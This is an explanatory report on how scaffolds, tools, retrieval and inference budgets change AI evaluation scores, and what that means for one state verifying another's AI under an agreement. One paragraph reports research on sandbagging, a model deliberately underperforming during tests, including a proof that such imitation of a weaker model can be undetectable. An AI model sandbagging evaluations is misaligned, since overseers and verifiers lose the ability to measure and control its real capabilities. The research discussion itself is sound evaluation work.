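# Scaffolding, tools and inference budgets: what testing a bare AI model can show about a rival state's full system

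## What is tested when a model is tested?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and how well. Developers run these tests before they release a product, and government bodies run them to look for dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks. The tests usually examine a *model*, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can answer questions, write software or plan a piece of work. People seldom use a model by itself. Other software supplies it with material, carries out its instructions and limits how much computation it can use, and the same model can succeed in one such setting and fail in another. This matters when one state wants to check what another state's AI can do and has only the model to examine.

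The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. For the purposes of verification, a *bare model* is a model run with only a generic program around it, few or no tools and modest computation. A *full system* is the model together with its owner's software, tools and data, and as much computation as the owner chooses to use.

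### One bug, fixed in one reply and in many

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and train it further. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. Running a trained model to get an output is called *inference*. Each run has a size limit, the *context window*, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one inference call, counting both input and output.

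Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates comes out one day short whenever the period includes 29 February. A programmer pastes the function into a chat window, describes the fault and asks for a repair. The model returns a corrected function in a single reply, and it may well be right. But suppose the fault is in a table of month lengths that the function reads from a second file, which is not in the context window. The model can draw only on the pasted text and what it learned in training, and nobody has run the new code.

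The same weights can also work on the same complaint inside a coding agent. A separate program, the *scaffold* (also called a harness), places the complaint in the context together with a list of commands that the model may request. The model first requests to open the function's file. The scaffold opens it, adds the text to the context and calls the model again. Through further requests, the model finds the table and runs the project's tests, one of which fails. The model writes a change that sets February to 29 days in every fourth year, and the scaffold runs the tests again. A test for the year 1900 that passed before the change now fails, because 1900 was not a leap year. The scaffold returns the error message, the model writes a second change, every test passes and the run ends. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a newsletter account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes much the same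 sequence for an ordinary bug-fix request.

The file search and the test runner are *tools*, meaning outside programs, instruments or services the model can call. The test suite is also a *verifier* because it reliably distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, at least as far as its tests reach. If the firm kept notes on its calendar rules, a search program could fetch the right page and place it in the context, which is called *retrieval*. The record of the run grows with every call. OpenAI says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, so many scaffolds use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the run can continue.

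The *inference budget*, or test-time compute, is the computation a model may spend on a task after training, measured in tokens, money or time. Even a single reply uses some of it, because current models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the calendar example, if the budget had run out after the first change, the 1900 test would have been failing, and a grader would have recorded a failure for weights that needed only one more step to succeed.

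The scaffold can also decide whether a model succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses interact, lists what a harness controls: how tools are presented to the model, how much of the record stays in context, what information the model gets about an error, and whether the agent tries again or ends the run. Models in that study started almost all repairs themselves, but success often depended on whether the harness returned the error in a form the model could use. A scaffold that reported only "tests failed", without the line about 1900, would have left the model to guess the cause.

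### Four inputs to one score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the score of model M under harness H. For questions between states it helps to split the harness into parts that a government could in principle ask about separately. Let

P(w, s, t, b)

be the performance of weights w in scaffold s, with tools and data t, on inference budget b. For a fixed set of tasks P can be the expected share that the system solves. It is an expectation because models usually choose their tokens partly by chance, so that two runs of the same system can end differently.

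Zhang and colleagues also describe the run as a feedback loop. The full record after k steps is xₖ, from which the scaffold selects a context c(xₖ). The model produces an action aₖ, drawn from probabilities that depend only on w and that context. The tools return an observation oₖ, and the scaffold combines xₖ, aₖ and oₖ into the next record, xₖ₊₁. The loop continues until the scaffold stops it or the budget b is used up. The model keeps no memory between steps except what the scaffold puts back into the context. So w determines how the model responds to a given context, s determines what that context contains, t determines which actions are possible and what they return, and b limits the number of actions.

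The effects of the four depend on one another. A clear error message does not help a model that cannot interpret it, and a large budget helps little if the scaffold loses track of the task. Evaluators therefore cannot measure a scaffold's contribution on one model and add it to another model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite coding tests in which changing the scaffold changed the same model's score by ten percentage points or more.

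*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that defines it as "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage". The policy's stated purposes include avoiding underestimating the model. Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, but unlike the other two it is further training and changes w. Mahran (2026) takes the same view in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation. When he draws the agent's boundary around the bare model, a prompt or a tool result is another input to the same agent, but a fine-tuned model is a different agent. If a host fine-tunes its model after the test, it is running w′ rather than the w that the evaluator measured.

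An older survey, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the improvements that developers make after the main training run into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. It compared them by *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to raise performance as much as the technique does. Most of these kinds of improvement change s, t or b but not the weights.

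### Why a success proves more than a failure

Every evaluator measures P at particular settings, s₁, t₁ and b₁. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, ran several models in one plain scaffold with compaction, supplied a command line and Python where the tasks needed them, and set a token cap far above the usual one. The researchers deliberately kept the methods simple to find the performance that general, reproducible techniques can reach, rather than to get the most out of each model.

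The owner of the model can choose other settings. Write Pmax(w) for the highest value of P(w, s, t, b) over all the scaffolds, tools and budgets that the owner can build and pay for. As long as the evaluator's own set-up is among them, which is a safe assumption for public software and an ordinary budget,

P(w, s₁, t₁, b₁) ≤ Pmax(w).

The score is a *lower bound*, meaning that the owner's system can reach at least that level. It does not give an *upper bound*, a level the system cannot exceed.

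The central argument of Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is that success on a task establishes a capability conclusively, while failure alone is not strong evidence that the capability is absent. They also limit what can be inferred from a success. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but it may perform better in real operations, which are not drawn from the set. Similarly, the successful run on the calendar bug proves that these weights can repair such a fault with file access and a good test suite, but not that they can do so in a project without tests.

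A model can fail a test for several reasons, and the score does not show which one applies. The weights may lack the ability, the scaffold may have hidden an error message, or a necessary tool may have been missing. The model may also have run out of budget, a possibility McFadyen and colleagues stress. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows an older distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether an elicitation effort has come close to the best possible.

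Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capability if they wrongly dismiss genuine failures as spurious. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns of this in its *Autonomy evals guide*, which covers how to estimate capability when elicitation may have fallen short. A failure that persists across many scaffolds, with ample tools and budgets, is better evidence of a real limit than a failure at one setting. It is hard to say how much better, because the model might still succeed at a setting nobody has tried.

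A model may also score low because it *sandbags*, that is, performs below its ability during a test, and more effort may not remove this problem. Mahran offers a proof that sandbagging can be undetectable in principle. A system that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and some more, can treat different inputs as the same and answer as if it drew fewer. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart has no way to fake the difference. Testing can therefore show that a system lacks an ability, but if a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of behaviour reveals the hidden ability. The proof covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which a task requires but which is not enough to do the task, and it leaves out systems that carry memory from one test item to the next. It also does not establish that any existing model could keep up an exact imitation.

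### The host and the evaluator

Suppose two states agree that neither will operate an AI system able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help, or that each will declare the level its best system has reached. The *host* is the state whose AI is under test, and the *evaluator* is the foreign or international body that tests it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. If the agreed limit is a score θ on a set of tasks, the host complies if Pmax(w) is below θ for every model w it runs. The evaluator receives either the weights or access through an *API*, an interface through which outsiders send requests to a model that its owner runs, and measures P(w, s₁, t₁, b₁). A result at or above θ reveals a breach, but a result below θ does not settle whether tests of w alone can bound what the host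 gets from w at its own settings.

On the related problem of misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer can sometimes arrange this by giving evaluators versions without safety training and the means to fine-tune, while keeping the weights from everyone else. Between states, the host has the advantage, because it already owns the weights, wrote the scaffold that goes with them, holds data the evaluator has never seen and sets its own budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes adversaries that may spend billions of dollars to get around verification. An evaluator cannot readily estimate such an adversary's skill at elicitation because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, that information is classified.

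Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a presentation for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose base model was trained with less computation than the amount that triggers stricter regulation. Tested alone, at a standard budget, the model also scores below the thresholds for dangerous capability. Its operator then adds code execution and web retrieval. The agent lists a target's possible weak points, tries out pieces of attack code, and looks up current public disclosures of software flaws. In the notation above, P(w, s₁, t₁, b₁) is below θ, but P(w, s₂, t₂, b₂) may be above it, even though w is unchanged.

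Code execution, like the test suite for the calendar program, lets the model learn from a wrong first attempt before making a second. Retrieval gives it information about flaws that became public after training ended, which no examination of the weights could reveal. The host could honestly hand over the true weights, the evaluator could test them carefully, and the low score would be accurate for the conditions of the test. However, Caparelli Piochi did not measure such an agent, and the example shows only that a model with a low score can be part of a dangerous system. Whether a particular model would cross the threshold depends on how well it can use what the tools return, which in turn depends on its weights.

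No agreement of this kind binds the two leading AI powers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism. The two sides still expect to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

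The difference between a model and its system mattered less when tests consisted of exam questions. An exam question takes one reply, needs no tools and leaves little room for a host's settings to differ from an evaluator's. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of calls, all of which pass through the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects that a rapid shift of computation from training to use would derail regulation based on training computation, since such rules don't count computation during use.

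The trend may not be the same for all four inputs. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that later models, trained specifically for long tasks with tools, might rely less on scaffolds, though they called the prediction very uncertain. If they are right, an evaluator's plain scaffold would give results closer to those from the host's best one, but the host would still choose the tools, data and budget.

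## How much can a scaffold change what the same weights do?

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by running the same weights on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Published differences range from nothing to about 80 percentage points. Well-made coding scaffolds usually score within a few points of one another. The largest differences appear when one scaffold throws away information that the model needs later in the task.

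### What a scaffold controls

The simplest common design is the ReAct loop, short for "reason and act", in which the model reasons, requests an action, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The calendar repair followed this pattern. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested a minimal scaffold of this kind, the open-source mini-SWE-agent. It gives the model a single command-line tool and ends the attempt when the record no longer fits in the context window.

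Larger scaffolds also manage the record of earlier work so that the model can continue a task. The scaffold can keep the model's private reasoning for later calls or delete it. If it deletes the reasoning, the model can see what it did but not why, and has to work out the situation again. When the context window is full, the scaffold can use *truncation*, which drops the oldest messages, including any early discoveries that the model has not repeated since. It can instead use *compaction*, which replaces those messages with a summary, so the model loses only what the summary leaves out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also used *context resets*, in which the scaffold clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover of the work so far and the next steps. It added resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model tended to finish work prematurely as it approached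 the context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this.

A scaffold can also call the same weights in several roles. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) describes Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds. Before every action, the model works out a strategy in one call, proposes actions in several parallel calls, and compares the proposals in further calls. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. The extra calls are worthwhile if the model recognises a good action more reliably than it produces one at the first attempt.

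Stopping rules determine what happens when the model gets stuck. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and sorted the failures by type. Each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which was much the same with either model. In Goose, most failed runs stopped without a solution. In OpenHands, failed runs more often ended with a plausible but wrong solution or used up the limit of 40 turns.

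Some scaffolds make the important decisions and leave the model little to do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests of this kind in which seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical outputs. A score from such a test reflects the scaffold and almost nothing about the model. A host could likewise write part of an ability into ordinary software, and examining the weights would not reveal it.

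### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to learn each game's rules and goal by playing it. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players. An agent that forgets what it has learned must use more actions to relearn it, so scores depend heavily on memory.

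In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness. After every game action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI built another version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Part of the gain came from solving new levels. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in the new one.

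ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, made a similar comparison in September 2026 on a different set of games, the Semi-Private set. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's newer model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

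| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

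With the Provider Adapter, the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and at low effort the difference was 80 points. The Adapter was cheaper in every row, so extra computation cannot explain its higher scores. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Adapter. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. That result also complicates OpenAI's explanation, because with reasoning switched off there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other feature of the Adapter, presumably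 produced most of the gain at that setting.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every developer's model alike. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models and runs them in its own products with retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without these features does not match real use. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, found an even larger effect in its own tests.

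ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions and will publish both results from now on. The neutral harness suits comparisons between developers. The production settings are the better guide for an evaluator who wants to know what a host can do internally, because the host is free to use them. If two states had agreed to limit scores on these games to 80%, Astra's scores would have been within the limit at every reasoning effort in the Standard harness and above it at every reasoning effort in the Adapter.

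Results from different harnesses are also easy to mix up. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra's score in the Standard harness is 62.7%, still a very large advance. TNW also reports that the chip company Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. That case is more encouraging for evaluators because Nvidia did not make the model, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes find the scaffold a model needs.

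### Three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons concern one kind of task and, for the most part, one developer's models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) covers a wider range of both. GAIA questions are written for general assistants and call for web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions before collecting data. He tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 139 of the questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each.

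One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. In another, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts with tools, and a rater accepted the work or asked for a revision. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools, and a fresh call then carried it out.

The largest gap was at Level 2, where Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with a planner, actor and rater and 56% in the ReAct loop. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software could not read, a fault that mainly affected the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Neither figure is quite right, because counting the failed runs treats a connection fault as a failure of the scaffold, while excluding them leaves out runs that may not be typical, since the fault arose when the model fetched web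 pages. The fault did not affect the other developers' models, whose gaps at Level 2 were 17 points for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, with the faulty runs removed, the Claude models fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may manage easy questions in any scaffold but still need a good one for hard questions, although the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

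The comparison can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools, because the ReAct runs had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and they lacked a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about as much over ReAct from one structured scaffold as from the other. Those two scaffolds shared the same tools, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. The gap might shrink with reasoning on, because a separate planner may supply planning that a model would otherwise do in its own reasoning. Of 6,255 intended runs, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were missing some runs.

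As with the Provider Adapter, the structured scaffolds did better without doing more work. At Level 2, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the structured scaffolds. It also wrote more output tokens and recovered from tool errors less often.

### Commercial coding scaffolds against plain ones

METR tested whether its own simple, general scaffolds miss abilities that developers' polished products would reveal, and found no statistically significant difference in *time horizon*. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. When it resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex did better than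 Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

The commercial products were at some disadvantage because their developers designed them to work with a person who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR had also adapted the products only roughly. A version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

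Liu and Han found another reason for caution about scaffold gains. Most earlier comparisons ran each model once in each scaffold, but repeated runs of the same setup can differ by as much as 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third coding scaffold, OpenCode, and compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. Four of the models attempted 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds for these models, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks it completed in all three. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun did.

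Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on the large pool. OpenCode does not continue a reply that hits the length limit, and the lower scores coincided with replies being cut off this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was another exception, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Less familiar types of work can also produce larger gaps. *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can move software from one operating system to another, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 21 Linux tasks (23.1%) in OpenHands and 10 (11.0%) in SWE-agent. Some of that difference may be chance variation between runs.

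The scaffold mattered a lot on ARC-AGI-3 but little in most of the coding tests. One likely reason is that a model working on software can use the project itself as memory. The files, the tests and the model's own changes all stay on disk, so a model that has lost part of its record can read them again. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, a model's only memory was its notes. How well a scaffold connects to the test matters too. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A faulty scaffold is therefore a bigger risk to an evaluation than a plain one.

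Scaffolds differ far more in token use than in score. Vats and Golev found pass rates within 8 points of one another, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The scaffold's effect on token use also depends on the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three open-weight models, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. Under a fixed inference budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens per solved task could make the same model score lower.

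### Rankings and safety scores

Starace cites two studies that seem to find scaffolds less important. In the first, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used records from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, to look for a way to predict an agent's result on a whole benchmark from a selection of its tasks. In one test, he fitted his predictions on agents using all scaffolds but one, then applied them to agents using the remaining one. With the best selection of tasks, he still ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly. His score predictions lost more accuracy. R², the share of the variation in scores that they explained, was 0.90 when he left out one agent at a time and 0.65 when he left out a whole scaffold.

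However, each agent in Ndzomga's data was a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, so he did not test whether one model stays ahead of another when both move to a new scaffold. Liu and Han's results bear on that more directly. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last of the seven models in all three scaffolds. Models of similar strength changed places between scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20 or 21 tasks and HY4-Preview solved 24 to 26. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and HY4-Preview solved 21 to 24.

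A scaffold change is therefore unlikely to reverse the order of two models whose scores are far apart. But an agreement that sets a maximum score depends on a model's actual score, which is less stable than its rank. Rankings would help more if the states chose a reference model and agreed that no permitted system may outperform it.

The second study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), examined safety scores such as resistance to social bias and to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models, asked directly and through three scaffolds. A ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin he had set in advance as negligible. The third scaffold, *map-reduce*, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to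 a separate call and combines the answers. This usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, so the separate calls answered a different kind of question.

These averages combine effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The study also provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a scaffold can add little when a task has no long record to manage and no actions to check. Most of the items were multiple-choice questions that a model can answer in one reply, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool.

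### Gains that may come from extra inference

A scaffold can also raise a score by making the model work longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four agents based on Codex on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The first was told to continue until the task was complete. The second differed only in that it was told to stop and report when it met a problem or was unsure. A script, not a person, answered each report by restating the goal and telling the model to carry on. The third added a script that restarted a level after the game was lost. The model already knew this rule but had previously applied it itself. The fourth was built for ARC-AGI-3, with prescribed ways of organising observations and a written description of each game that the model had to maintain.

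The table shows results for the weakest and strongest of the four model settings he tried. Token use is in millions, with input tokens counted at less than full weight.

| Agent | GPT-5.5 (high): score | GPT-5.5 (high): cost | GPT-5.6 Sol (max): score | GPT-5.6 Sol (max): cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until done | 27.6% | 9.4 | 89.6% | 15.3 |
| Stop and report | 34.9% | 14.2 | 91.0% | 18.0 |
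| With scripted restarts | 45.9% | 42.2 | 93.3% | 18.9 |
| Built for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 64.1 | 97.9% | 26.3 |

Higher scores came with higher costs at every setting. With GPT-5.5, the specialised agent nearly doubled the score and used almost seven times as many tokens. Rodionov does not claim to know how much of the gain comes from better procedures and how much from additional inference. Success may also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches another level keeps working. On other tests, the new instruction helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, at higher cost each time, but made little difference on practical command-line tasks.

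Changing the scaffold (s) can also change the inference budget (b). To separate their effects, evaluators must compare scaffolds at equal spending, which requires knowing how scores grow with the budget. The Provider Adapter scored higher at lower cost, so a larger budget does not explain its gain. The evidence so far does not show the same for Rodionov's agents.

On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 89.6% in Rodionov's simplest agent. The last increase wasn't due to the scaffold alone, because Codex gave the model a command line, Python and a folder for its files, and Rodionov set his own limit on actions. Still, an evaluator who stopped after OpenAI's correction would have had good reason to think the problem was solved, yet would have measured less than half the score that the same weights reached in Rodionov's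 agent.

### Whether training absorbs the scaffold

Developers can move some of a scaffold's work into the weights by training models on long tasks until the models plan, check their work and keep notes without prompting. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes scaffolds as assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and warns that these go out of date as models improve. It gives the example of context resets, which Anthropic added for Sonnet 4.5 and had to reconsider when it ran the same scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats deciding what to remove as a normal part of maintaining a scaffold.

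Coding scores fit this account. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists SWE-bench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with the much more elaborate OpenHands.

But scores also converge as they approach 100%, whether or not the scaffold becomes less useful. In Rodionov's results, the specialised agent added 26 points for GPT-5.5 at high effort and 8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, so the stronger model seems to have needed it less. Yet it removed a larger share of the stronger model's shortfall from a perfect score, 79% compared with 35% for the weaker model. Starace's Level 2 results and the large gap for GPT-6 Astra also count against a general rule that better models need less scaffolding.

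Training can make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. OpenAI similarly explains its ARC-AGI-3 scores by saying that the official harness withheld features the company uses when training its models. Barnett and Thiergart predicted that later models would rely less on scaffolds, but that may be true only inside the host's own scaffold. Even if the host simplified its scaffold over time, the weights could still do worse in an evaluator's scaffold, no matter how simple both were.

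There may also be a limit to how much of a scaffold's function a model can learn through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can be capable of every step in a scaffold's procedure yet unable to represent the whole procedure. Reproducing the procedure inside one model might take a larger model or more reasoning steps. If more reasoning steps were enough, developers could drop the scaffold, but the model would need a larger inference budget.

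Building a good scaffold used to take skilled engineers, but AI models can now do some of that work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The best scaffold raised one model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold based on human ideas. Models that were stronger to begin with gained less, because they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct, and a clumsy scaffold could spoil answers that were already right. A host could have its best model write a scaffold for every task an agreement covers. An evaluator could do the same, but it would have to use a weaker model if the host is ahead.

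## What do tools and retrieval add?

A scaffold controls when a model can call a tool. The tool may return an exact calculation, a lasting record, information the weights do not contain, or a check on an answer. Tools raise current models' test scores by half a point to more than 50 points, depending on which of these the task needs. A foreign evaluator can supply its own calculator but cannot reproduce the host's secret files.

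### What a tool call returns

A model writes by choosing likely next tokens, which makes long calculations unreliable. If someone asks how many days separate 3 March 1887 and 19 August 2026, the model may give a slightly wrong number. If it instead writes two lines of Python and the scaffold runs them, the answer is exact as long as the code is correct. The model still has to recognise that the question needs a calculation.

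Files give a model a memory that outlasts its context window. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in the window from the much larger amount that an agent can reach through tools. The PRO-LONG scaffold writes every action and observation from a game into a log, which the model searches with code. Some logs grew to 320,000 lines, of which the model read only a small part each turn. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a similar feature in Codex. The model can keep notes after the window fills and search earlier windows for details that compaction might have dropped, such as why a repair failed.

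A search engine, a customer database or a laboratory instrument can supply facts that were not in the training data. A test suite or a proof checker can reject a wrong answer. One tool may do several jobs. A Python interpreter, for example, can calculate, store results and test them.

Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 tools one at a time on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. With the log and read-only file access, the model scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%. With all the tools but no log, it scored 24.0%, about the same as with the log but no search or code, and far below the 41.2% it scored with both the log and the tools.

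### How retrieval works

Retrieval starts with an *index*, which a program builds by cutting documents into passages and recording what each one is about. A common method is to store each passage's *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When a question arrives, the model or the scaffold writes a *query*, and the program computes an embedding for it too. The program then compares the query q with each passage d, often by

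sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It fetches the text of the best matches, perhaps five passages, and the scaffold inserts them into the context next to the question. The model loses the information once the passages leave the context.

Suppose the firm with the faulty calendar program calculates interest as if every month had 30 days, and only its staff handbook records this rule. A retrieval system can match a query about counting days for interest to a passage headed "day-count convention", although the two share few words. With the passage in its context, the model can write the function the firm needs. Otherwise it will probably write one that follows the ordinary calendar, which is wrong for this firm, and it could not discover the firm's rule by reasoning for longer.

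Retrieval can fail at every stage. The handbook may be missing from the index, the query may be too vague, or the right passage may rank sixth when the program fetches five. Designers also have to choose what to store. Summaries are easier to search, but as Fox and colleagues note, they can lose details that turn out to matter later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. PRO-LONG instead stores everything and has the model search the log with code, without embeddings.

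### A checker in a task of twenty steps

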